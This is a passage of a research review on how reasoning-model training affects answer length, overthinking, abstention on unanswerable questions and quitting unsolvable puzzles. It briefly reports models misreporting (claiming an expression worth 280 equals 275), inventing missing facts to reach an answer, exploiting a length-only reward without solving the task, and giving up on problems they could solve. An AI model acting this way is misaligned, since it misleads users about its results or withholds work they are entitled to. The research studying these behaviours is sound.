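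One prompt asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting. In the reinforcement-trained model's response, 14 tokens had changed rank, mostly words that suited the task, such as "formally". In the other model's response, 158 had changed, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and many repetitions of "Wait". This is only one email, and the counts partly reflect length because longer responses contain more tokens that can change rank. The models also differed on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The KL divergence, which measures how far a model's token probabilities differ from the base model's, was 0.019 for the reinforcement-trained model and 0.283 for a version that had imitated solutions written without a thinking stage. Reinforcement left the model's ordinary writing nearly unchanged, without the mannerisms of mathematical reasoning that imitation introduced.

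### Better answers without longer ones

Ability and effort can transfer separately. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a base model's scores on programming (from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench) and conversational question answering (from 10.0% to 28.2% on CoQA). A copy trained to imitate long solutions did worse than the base model on both, scoring 21.9% and 1.7%. It also fell from 69.2% to 42.3% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where the reinforcement-trained copy scored 70.0%. None of these scores measures how long either model worked.

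Accuracy and answer length often changed independently in studies that measured both. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, mathematics training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 79.7% to 92.2%, while its answers used 24% fewer tokens. Its accuracy on HumanEval rose from 79.8% to 91.4% with well under half the tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers on HumanEval more than doubled in length, while its accuracy rose by half a percentage point.

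Math-RLVR improved at everyday requests too. After a correction for length, an automatic judge preferred its AlpacaEval answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 29.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the base model. Its answers had become shorter, so extra length can't explain the gain.

Some of these improvements come from learning how to present an answer. Math-RLVR's score on HumanEval fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through its training problems, then reached 81.1% after five, although the problems included almost no programming. Yin and colleagues attribute such early swings mostly to how quickly a model learns the response format. A base model can score badly because it doesn't stop generating text or doesn't put its answer in the required place, and practice on mathematics corrects this. Yin and colleagues also checked the errors on mathematics problems and found that most of the gain there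 came from better reasoning.

### When training shortens responses

If longer attempts at a problem succeed no more often than shorter ones, a correctness-only reward does not favor longer reasoning, and the reasoning may disappear. Responses can shorten even in mathematics training. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), GRPO with a correctness reward steadily shortened a model's responses to competition problems. A reward for format and length that ignored correctness shortened them for the first 30 steps and then lengthened them.

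In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. This is the longest sequence of rising values that keeps the list's order, skipping numbers where necessary. For 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, it is 335, 452, 606, with a length of 3. The reward checked only the subsequence's length. Within a few updates, the model nearly stopped writing out its reasoning and gave bare answers.

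The lists had between 5 and 16 numbers, so the correct length was always a small whole number that a model could estimate without finding the sequence. The trained model seems to have done this. Simple features of the list, such as its size and how often the numbers rose, explained about 74% of the variation in the trained model's answers and none in the original model's. After training, the model gave the right length more consistently but was still poor at naming the right sequence.

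Alam and Rastogi then reserved a tenth of the reward for following a format that included a section of reasoning. A wrong answer earned 0.1 with the section and 0 without it, so the model always had a reason to write one. Responses stayed close to their original length, though this run also had a higher token limit. Accuracy ended at about the same level. The share of responses containing computer code rose from 35% to nearly all, but the model did not work through the code to reach its answer.

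Even for the same model and task, the prompt can determine whether responses grow or shrink during training. Fang, Zha and Di (2025), in *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, trained models to predict from short service alerts how long delays on New York's transit system would last. Most runs gave partial or full credit for predictions close enough to the true duration. When the prompt told a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to think step by step, its responses grew from about 900 tokens to between 1,400 and 1,600. When the prompt supplied typical durations for each kind of incident, its responses shrank from about 1,700 tokens to between 600 and 800.

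An alert averages only 28 tokens, so it contains little to reason about, and with a table of typical durations, much of the task is looking up a number. With a prompt that only listed the kinds of incident, most of the other models started with responses of about 230 to 720 tokens and ended below 300. Training also penalised overlong responses, which may explain some of the shortening but not why the distilled model's responses grew longer with one prompt and shorter with another.

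For models that use tools, the scoring of unfinished attempts also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. An attempt that reached 8,192 tokens without an answer scored 0. One reward gave 1 only for an exact match with the reference answer, and another gave partial credit for shared words. In the longest runs, partial credit reduced the average attempt from 6,435 tokens to 3,694, mainly because the model searched 3.4 times instead of 6.6. Under the exact-match reward, attempts first shortened and then grew back to 6,031 tokens.

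The researchers suspect that the token limit acted as a hidden length penalty. Suppose one of five attempts earns 0.4 for a partly correct answer, three earn 0.2, and the last runs out of tokens and earns 0. GRPO gives the unfinished attempt an advantage of −1.58, so training discourages it. Under the exact-match reward all five earn 0, so the model learns nothing about finishing from the group, which may be why it keeps searching. The evidence for this is correlational, and the starting model may already have favoured short searches. The difference carried over to unfamiliar question sets. Across four sets of questions that each require several facts, including three sets the model had not trained on, it failed to complete 22.8% of attempts after exact-match training and 12.7% after training with partial credit alone.

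### Training on programming

Training on programming doesn't have a consistent effect on length either. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained models on one subject at a time. Responses became shorter in programming, logic and questions about tables, became longer in mathematics and science, and stayed about the same in simulation tasks. But in *ReCode* (2025), training a model to use updated programming interfaces lengthened its responses from about 300 to 400 tokens. Both results concern the tasks used in training, so they don't show how training on programming affects the length of essays or answers to medical questions.

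The cross-domain study found one sign that answer length transfers between subjects. Training on logic alone shortened logic answers from the start. When the researchers trained a model on all six subjects together, its logic answers grew longer before they shortened, apparently because training on the other subjects had lengthened them. Answers about tables stayed short throughout, so the effect was not uniform.

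### Whether trained brevity spreads

Eisenberger's theory covers low effort as well as high, so it predicts that a model rewarded for short mathematics answers will also work less on other tasks.

Developers already give such rewards to control costs. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a common method adds a length term to the task reward, such as a penalty for every response above 4,000 tokens. Some versions penalize only correct responses. If two of eight responses are correct and the longer one loses half a point for its length, GRPO gives the short correct response an advantage of +2.33, the long correct one +0.90 and each wrong one −0.54. This scheme comes close to Eisenberger's condition of rewarding success at low effort. Comparing the length of such a model's answers to unrelated questions before and after training would test his prediction.

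Training a model to imitate short solutions provides a partial version of the test. After this training in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote 23% to 50% less on four of the six tests outside mathematics. It also became less accurate on all of them except GPQA. Training mostly on mathematics can therefore shorten answers in other subjects. But the model wrote more on the two programming tests, where its answers had originally been shortest, and a general unwillingness to work would not have lengthened them. Since the model was not rewarded for brevity, the result is better evidence that it copied a style than that it learned to prefer low effort.

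Reinforcement gave a different result in the model that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its mathematics answers shrank by more than half and became much more accurate on competition problems, so it was rewarded for succeeding with less writing. If low effort spread as Eisenberger describes, its answers on science and logic should also have shrunk, but they grew longer. A run with an explicit length penalty would be a stronger test, because the reward here did not specifically favour short answers and the lost text may have been repetition that never helped.

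## Comparisons of released models on easy and unanswerable questions

Most of the training experiments used small models and short runs. Released models are larger and had much more training, but the models being compared usually differ in several ways. These comparisons are most useful on easy questions, where long reasoning adds little, and on unanswerable ones, where no amount of reasoning can produce a correct answer.

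### Easy questions

The standard example of overthinking comes from Xingyu Chen and co-workers, who found in late 2024 that reasoning models could write hundreds of tokens when asked for 2 plus 3 (recounted in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Later studies also measured whether the extra text improved accuracy.

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on simple tasks in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*. Users can switch thinking on or off in the Qwen3 models, so the researchers could compare each model in both modes. The table gives results for the largest, which has 235 billion parameters.

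| Task | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Words, thinking off | Words, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade word problems | 97.4% | 100% | 47 | 320 |
| Fifth-grade word problems | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Date arithmetic, easiest level | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Date arithmetic, hardest level | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

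On first-grade problems, thinking made the answers seven times as long and removed the last few errors. It helped more on harder problems, although the GSM8K score without thinking looks low compared with the 95.9% that *ARM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports for GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from 2024. On tasks that mainly required finding or recalling a fact, including spotting questions that a passage doesn't answer, thinking had negligible benefit at every model size.

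A reward based only on correctness would favour the 270 extra words on first-grade problems, even for an accuracy gain of 2.6 percentage points. The model also wrote more on harder problems, so it wasn't applying the same effort everywhere. Both results could occur without effort having become rewarding in itself.

Extra reasoning helped even less on commonsense questions. Wu and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-4o answered 85.9% correctly with an average of 192 tokens. Three reasoning models used more tokens and scored slightly lower: o1-preview scored 85.5% with 573 tokens, o4-mini 84.7% with 502, and DeepSeek-R1 83.3% with 918.

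These models come from different developers or generations, so comparing two more closely related models is more informative. Qwen2.5-14B scored 79.9% with 56 tokens, and the version that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 scored 80.6% with 816 tokens. Part of the difference in length comes from the prompt, which showed Qwen2.5-14B a short worked example.

Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could answer in several formats on request. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 84.1% when it answered directly, using 10 tokens, and 84.0% when it reasoned at length, using 259 tokens. On OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, long reasoning raised accuracy from 81.8% to 87.4%.

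Their training runs suggest how a model comes to reason at length about everything. The models first learned the answer formats by imitation and used a mixture of them. Ordinary GRPO on commonsense and mathematics questions made long reasoning dominant within about ten steps, because it was the most accurate format overall. The 7-billion-parameter model's average answer on OpenBookQA grew from 150 tokens to 651. The training data did not include OpenBookQA but did include similar commonsense questions, so this increase isn't transfer from mathematics alone. When the researchers temporarily gave extra reward to correct answers in rarer formats, the average stayed at 159 tokens. These results fit the answering-habit explanation well, since reinforcement made one style dominant and the model used it even where a ten-token answer would have been enough.

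### When more reasoning loses the right answer

Extra reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off each reasoning trace after every step and made the model answer from the partial trace. They counted a loss whenever at least one partial trace led to the right answer but the full trace led to a wrong one.

Qwen3 finished with the right answer 55.8% of the time on GPQA's science questions, but it had reached the right answer at some point on 77.9% of them. On the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, the figures were 58.3% and 91.7%.

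These gaps overstate the harm, because a model that switches among four options will sometimes pick the right one by luck. Luck doesn't fully explain them, however, because in tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues found more losses on free-form questions (24%), where lucky guesses are less likely, than on multiple-choice ones (11%). The gaps also don't show that models should stop sooner. Finding the right moment to stop required an answer key, and a rule that stopped once the answer had stayed the same for five steps lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

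GPQA and the AIME are hard, whereas AI2D asks about school science diagrams. On AI2D, five models that reason about images had a right answer but ended with a wrong one on 4% to 8% of questions. Full reasoning still scored higher than answering immediately, by about a point or less, so it must have corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong.

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K-Zero, a set of questions that need almost no calculation. The model solved only 72.9% of these questions, compared with 94.2% of ordinary GSM8K problems. It also wrote slightly more on GSM8K-Zero (613 tokens compared with 551). When a prompt asked it to check for missing information and then give the shortest possible answer, its GSM8K-Zero score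 rose to 89.6%. Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to fewer errors from overthinking. That is plausible, but they didn't check whether the wrong answers had been right earlier in the trace.

### Questions with a missing premise

If a problem asks how far James runs in a week of sprints but doesn't say how long each sprint is, it has no single answer. Fan and colleagues made 582 questions like this by deleting one number from GSM8K problems, then had people remove any that were still solvable. They gave models the altered and original questions, and GPT-4o judged whether each response identified the gap and declined to answer or asked for the missing fact.

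| Model | Type | Tokens, intact question | Tokens, premise removed | Abstention, premise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Ordinary | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| Qwen 32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |
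| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than two and a half times as much on questions with a missing premise as on intact ones, and abstained on only about one in six of them. The ordinary models wrote slightly less when a premise was missing and abstained on nearly half of those questions. o1 also wrote more than twice as much when a premise was missing, but it had the highest abstention rate in the table, so a model can reason at length about these questions and still abstain often.

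Response length depends partly on whether a model abstains, because it can stop once it notices the missing information but has to keep writing if it keeps looking for an answer. Some of DeepSeek-R1's extra tokens therefore result from its failure to abstain, and aren't evidence of a separate tendency to work longer.

Three of the models in the table are based on Qwen2.5-32B. The two trained to imitate long reasoning abstained much less often than the ordinary version.

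The results also depend on how obvious the flaw is. When Fan and colleagues attached a question to an unrelated story, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 84% of the questions and the ordinary models on 92% to 99%. When they asked about formulas whose variables had no values, such as ln(*a* + *b*), DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 6%. On these formulas, o1 (78%) and o3-mini (76%) abstained more often than two ordinary models, GPT-4o (70%) and Gemini 1.5 (20%). When asked only for the value of *a*, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

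Small differences in these figures mean little. Peng and colleagues ran the distilled Qwen model on the same altered GSM8K problems and got 38.1% abstention with 1,249 tokens, while Fan and colleagues had got 24.6% with 2,302. Differences in sampling settings or judging could explain the gap. The difference between o1 and the ordinary models is about as large as this gap, so o1 may be no better at abstaining. The loss in DeepSeek-R1 is about twice as large as the gap.

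### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from. They compared a Llama 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects in which they had improved most. On one word problem, s1.1 made up the missing facts and used them to reach an answer.

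Both reasoning models had learned by imitating long solutions, so the 24% drop isn't direct evidence about RLVR. In Tulu 3, RLVR lowered abstention recall by only 1 or 2 points.

The researchers then varied how long s1.1 could reason by interrupting it after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and forcing a final answer. With more reasoning, accuracy rose on answerable questions, but the model abstained about as often on altered GSM8K problems and less often on the UMWP word problems. The distilled DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but changing o1's "reasoning effort" setting gave mixed results.

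This test used one model throughout, so differences in training can't explain the trend, but interruption could. A model that has to reply after 512 tokens may not have reached an answer yet, which makes it easier to express uncertainty. With 4,096 tokens, the same model has had enough time to generate an unsupported answer.

The main comparison also limited reasoning to 4,000 tokens before forcing an answer. On Fan and colleagues' altered GSM8K problems, s1.1 averaged more than 5,000 tokens, so the limit probably cut off many of its traces. The benchmark doesn't show whether s1.1 would have abstained if allowed to finish.

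The reasoning traces often contained doubts that the final answers left out, so the judge found more expressions of uncertainty when Kirichenko and colleagues gave it both to read. Counting those expressions as abstentions lowered precision, especially for s1.1, whose training had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. Uncertainty in a trace is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised a question as unanswerable, because the model may express doubt about answerable questions too.

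In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models on unanswerable competition problems. They took the problems from the set that Song, Shi and Zhao built for *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models abstained on 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise, they either invented a missing detail or kept reasoning until they hit a limit of 10,000 tokens.

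The researchers interrupted these failed attempts at words such as "wait" and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that would have run to the limit, the model correctly abstained at one of the interruptions. Models could also often explain the flaw when asked why a question was unanswerable, although that prompt reveals that the question has no answer. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity avoids this problem, and by the end of the reasoning it could usually tell answerable from unanswerable questions with more than 80% accuracy. The information needed to abstain was therefore often present in the network, even when the answer didn't reflect it.

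Kirichenko and colleagues restored some of this behaviour with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that described situations in which a model shouldn't answer. The prompt raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. The researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, but it shows that training hadn't removed the ability to abstain. Such an instruction could override either a habit of answering or a goal of giving users what they asked for, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

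### Deference and first guesses

Peng and colleagues suggest that models overthink because they defer too much to the user, an explanation that doesn't depend on rewards for correct answers. On this view, training on human approval makes a model reluctant to challenge a question, so it doubts its own work instead and keeps checking.

One explanation for overthinking is that models learn to defer to users. The evidence offered for it is the effect of a prompt that tells the model to look for missing information before reasoning deeply, then either state what is missing or answer briefly. On the altered GSM8K problems, the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's abstention from 43.0% to 81.9% and cut its average response from 2,957 tokens to 530. But the prompt asks for exactly this behaviour, so it would probably work whatever the cause of overthinking. The Tulu 3 results count against the explanation,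 because preference training raised abstention, whereas learning to defer to users should have lowered it.

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a model forms a quick guess as soon as it reads a question, and that a conflict between this guess and its reasoning leads to more checking. To measure the guess, they made models answer immediately without reasoning, 64 times per question, and compared these guesses with the answer the model reached by reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 counted letters in words, it averaged 736 tokens on the half of the questions where its guesses were furthest from its reasoned answer and 557 on the other half. Across three models and three sets of tasks, the difference in length ranged from 21% to 43%.

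The reasoning up to the first answer was about the same length in both groups, and the extra text came afterwards, while the model was rechecking. This is evidence against the possibility that harder questions produced both the worse guesses and the longer reasoning.

The researchers also deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a distilled 14-billion-parameter model reached its first answer. This removed 31% to 53% of the text that normally followed, with little effect on accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, average length fell from 10,796 tokens to 7,706, while accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.7%.

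This is good evidence that the question keeps prompting further checks. It is weaker evidence that the guess is the cause, because deleting the question would also interrupt a general habit of working on whatever question is in view. In a second experiment, training wrong guesses into a model made its overthinking worse, which supports the first-guess account more directly. First-guess bias could also coexist with any effect of RLVR. The bias would explain when a model rechecks its work, while rewards for correct answers could explain why rechecking is common.

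### Models of 2026

The 2025 pattern persists in some comparisons but no longer holds for reasoning models in general. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, a September 2026 paper, compared reasoning models with their ordinary versions. The gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained was larger in the reasoning models. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, though four of the six pairs accounted for that result. The reasoning models' traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention, so at least some of the loss is reversible.

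*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) isolated the effect of thinking by switching it on and off in 13 models. The questions were about features added to the video game Minecraft after the models' training data ended, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. A good response admits that the model doesn't know. The models answered from memory alone in one condition and also received passages from an older version of the game's wiki in the other. The table shows how often five of the models admitted not knowing the answer.

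| Model | Memory only, thinking off | Memory only, thinking on | With passages, thinking off | With passages, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 49.0% | 11.4% | 44.7% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0% | 22.2% | 35.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 6.7% | 87.7% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 0.5% | 36.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |

Without passages, thinking significantly lowered abstention in eight of the 13 models and raised it in none. With passages, the effect varied by model. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered from memory, thinking also raised its accuracy on answerable questions from 23.8% to 38.5%.

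In many of the cases where thinking stopped a model from abstaining, the model instead denied that the item existed. Qwen3 32B, for example, answered that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would therefore give 0 points (the correct answer is 4). Thakur and colleagues don't count such denials as abstentions, and counting them would change their finding about thinking. Thinking made these models less likely to respond that they didn't know, but not always more likely to supply an answer.

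The newest models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, an October 2026 benchmark, gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the choices, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra abstained on 0.2% and 0% of questions, respectively. The Gemini models abstained on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 48%, and OpenAI's newer ChatGPT Astra on 63%.

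Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one should have made the models abstain much more often. The largest increases were only about 11 percentage points, in Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the change was statistically significant in just two of the eight models. Astra's abstention rate rose from 63% to 74%, so if half the questions lacked a correct answer, only about 54% of its abstentions would be on those questions. Some abstentions may have been appropriate even when the correct answer was listed, because the model may not have known it. The models seem to differ mainly in how readily they abstain, and much less in how well they notice that the correct answer is missing.

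Whether a test offers a way to abstain also affects how models respond. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models answered questions about scientific data, sometimes after the researchers had withdrawn the data. When the choices included a statement that the data were insufficient, Claude Opus 5.5 picked it 59% of the time if the data had been withdrawn and never when they were intact. Without the data, it still gave the answer in the key 37% of the time, compared with 85% when the researchers didn't offer that option. The experiment used only 18 tasks, but the difference is large and suggests that tests without such an option make models look more determined to answer than they are.

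Some benchmarks now penalise guessing, as Kalai and colleagues recommended. One is AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and deducts points for wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the score still subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, as it did at launch, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined at most 10%. Even one of the strongest models of late 2026 would then have guessed on about two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

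## Studies of when models stop on problems they cannot solve

The numbers 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44 can make 151 if each is used once: 65 + 90 + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68). A model that can't find this solution may persist in three ways. It may stick with one approach, such as adding the largest numbers first. It may change approach repeatedly but keep working on the puzzle. Or it may stop and submit a wrong expression instead of admitting that it found none. A model can do the third without the first, for example by dropping every idea within a few lines and then guessing.

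Most of the problems in this section have answers, unlike the question about the dog's dose, so whether a model should stop depends on whether that model can solve the problem.

### Futile reasoning

The puzzle above comes from *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which uses "futile reasoning" to mean plausible but wrong work on problems beyond a model's ability. The researchers tested five open models on Countdown, a set of such puzzles with three to eight numbers each. Adding numbers makes the puzzles harder without requiring more knowledge.

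With an ordinary prompt, the models almost never gave up, although Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles wrong. Encouraging them to admit ignorance had some effect on the largest Qwen3 model and DeepSeek-V3.2 but none on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers looked more closely at Qwen3-32B with this encouragement. They counted a puzzle as within its ability if the model solved it in more than half of its attempts. The model answered puzzles beyond its ability in 20% of the results and gave up on puzzles within its ability in 3.4%. Its overconfident answers used two to three times as many tokens as giving up.

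Guan and colleagues sorted the futile responses into three patterns:

| Pattern | What the model does | Share of futile responses |
|---|---|---|
| Specious reasoning | Gives a wrong answer with a derivation that looks sound | 57–68%, depending on difficulty |
| Endless generation | Keeps proposing new attempts | 30–40% |
| Degenerate repetition | Repeats the same steps | 13%, falling to 2% as puzzles get harder |

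Specious reasoning, the most common pattern, can result from a failure of checking rather than a refusal to quit. In one example, a model had to make 17 and wrote an expression that used the number 6 twice. It checked the expression, missed the repetition and stopped. Because the expression had passed its check, the model had no failure to admit. In a more troubling example, a model made more than 50 failed attempts to reach 275, then submitted an expression worth 280 and asserted that it equalled 275. The shares in the table don't separate undetected mistakes from answers the model had enough information to identify as wrong.

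### Training a model to quit

Guan and colleagues' training method, CaRL, uses the same three-valued reward as Wei and colleagues: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for giving up and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that seldom gives up provides few examples of giving up to reward, so CaRL also creates some. For each wrong response, the training program keeps the reasoning, removes the final answer and inserts an apology. The model adds a short summary of how far it got, and the edited response receives a reward of 0.

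When all eight responses to a problem are wrong, plain GRPO makes no update. Adding eight edited copies that admit failure brings the average reward to −0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.5, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and each admission +1. If one of the eight responses is correct, there are seven wrong answers and seven edited copies. The correct answer still has the highest advantage, at +2.29, compared with +0.65 for each admission and −0.98 for each wrong answer.

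The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on 3,000 Countdown puzzles and tested them on new Countdown puzzles and on Sudoku. The table gives accuracy and the futile rate, the share of failures where the model gave a wrong answer instead of giving up. The imitation rows are for models trained to copy a fixed set of correct solutions and suitable refusals.

| Model | Training | Countdown accuracy | Countdown futile rate | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku futile rate |
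|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 59.7% | 65.5% | 46.9% | 89.4% |
| | Correctness-only reward | 64.1% | 99.0% | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| | Imitation | 59.1% | 17.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| | CaRL | 61.0% | 7.0% | 46.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 63.3% | 78.6% | 50.8% | 80.5% |
| | Correctness-only reward | 56.4% | 95.0% | 43.6% | 83.0% |
| | Imitation | 63.1% | 15.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| | CaRL | 67.3% | 1.0% | 44.9% | 36.0% |

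(The futile rates before training imply that the models gave up on 14% and 8% of Countdown puzzles, which is hard to square with the earlier finding that models almost never did.)

The skill of quitting transferred only partly to Sudoku. CaRL roughly halved the futile rate there, while accuracy barely fell for the smaller model and fell by 6 points for the larger. Imitation led both models to give up on nearly every Sudoku, similar to how it had led Wei and colleagues' model to decline mathematics problems it could solve.

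CaRL also affected subjects further from the training puzzles. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 0.8 points on the 2024 AIME and by 1.5 points on GPQA's science questions. Judging from a second score, which gives half a point for giving up, the trained model gave up on about 8% of its AIME attempts and 19% of its GPQA attempts. Before training, it had given up on almost none.

The three-valued reward without the edited examples lowered the 14B model's futile rate on Countdown to 23% but left the 8B model's at 99%. Guan and colleagues attribute the 8B result to a shortage of refusals to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 8B model gave up more often than the 14B model before training.

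CaRL taught the 8B model to admit failure without making it stop much sooner. On eight-number puzzles, the model admitted nearly all its failures after CaRL and nearly none after training with the three-valued reward alone, but it used only 13% fewer tokens on average (6,156 versus 7,042). This is probably because the edited examples keep the whole of a failed attempt and change only its ending.

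### Signals of failure inside the model

A model could quit at the right time only if it had some information about its chances. Researchers look for such information in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers,

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where *h* is the hidden state and the weights *w* and constant *b* come from fitting the probe to labelled examples. Here the probe predicts failure if *s* is above zero.

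Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, studied four open reasoning models working on competition mathematics. They fitted probes to the hidden state at the last token of the question, before any reasoning had begun. On held-out problems, the probes predicted with 96.7% to 98.9% accuracy whether the model would solve each one. Yet the models never abstained on the problems they failed, even when a system prompt encouraged them to.

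The probe's high accuracy shows that the hidden state contains information that predicts failure, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the model uses this information to decide when to stop. A probe could probably also detect whether a question was about geometry, but that wouldn't show that the topic affects when the model stops.

The probe's success also doesn't show that the information concerns the model's own ability. The problems came from several competitions of different difficulty, so a probe could do well by recognising the style of the harder ones. Zhang and colleagues also ran tests within and across competitions, but they accept that the signal may partly reflect difficulty. A stricter test would use equally difficult questions that one model solves and another doesn't. Researchers could test whether a model uses the signal by pushing its hidden state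 along *w* and checking whether the model gives up more often than after a random push of the same size.

The signal is useful either way. When the probe predicted failure, outside software began the response with a statement that the question was beyond the model's ability. The models then abstained on 97% to 99% of the problems they would have failed, and overall accuracy fell by at most 3.1 points. But the software triggered the abstentions, so this is no evidence that the models could have quit on their own.

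In the traces of all four models, the final answer was wrong whenever expressions of uncertainty outnumbered expressions of confidence. One trace contains several expressions of doubt before the model settles on 32, "given the time I've spent".

*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is about overthinking on problems the models can solve. On one problem, a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. More than half of the correct responses included such unnecessary steps.

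Huang and colleagues then searched among several continuations at each step and kept those with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. On 100 competition problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its average response from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. When the marker that ends the reasoning appeared among the candidates, it usually ranked first. Short, correct traces are therefore among the model's most probable, but random sampling often misses them. Saying that the model knows when to stop would overstate this result, because the search compares many continuations, while a model normally generates only one. The result also provides no evidence about problems for which no continuation reaches the answer.

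### Reasoning models that do give up

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) found that several models' failed attempts were shorter on harder problems. If models simply worked until something stopped them, these attempts should be at least as long as those on easier problems. The paper's benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems, most of them unsolved when the researchers collected them. The ten level 0 problems have known solutions, and solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough. The table shows the average number of tokens in failed attempts.

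| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 81,900 | 81,600 | 73,900 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65,600 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60,900 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |

When Claude Opus 4.6 failed, it wrote 27% less on the hardest problems than on the easiest (level 0). But it solved three of the ten level 0 problems, so the average of 101,700 tokens there comes from only seven attempts. From level 1 to level 3, its failed attempts became about 10% shorter, while Kimi K2.6's became 19% longer. Opus's failed attempts were still long, averaging 82,400 tokens compared with 43,800 for its successful ones.

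The goal-based explanation predicts this decline if a model estimates that it is unlikely to succeed. The decline would also occur if the model ran out of approaches to try sooner on problems unlike any in its training data.

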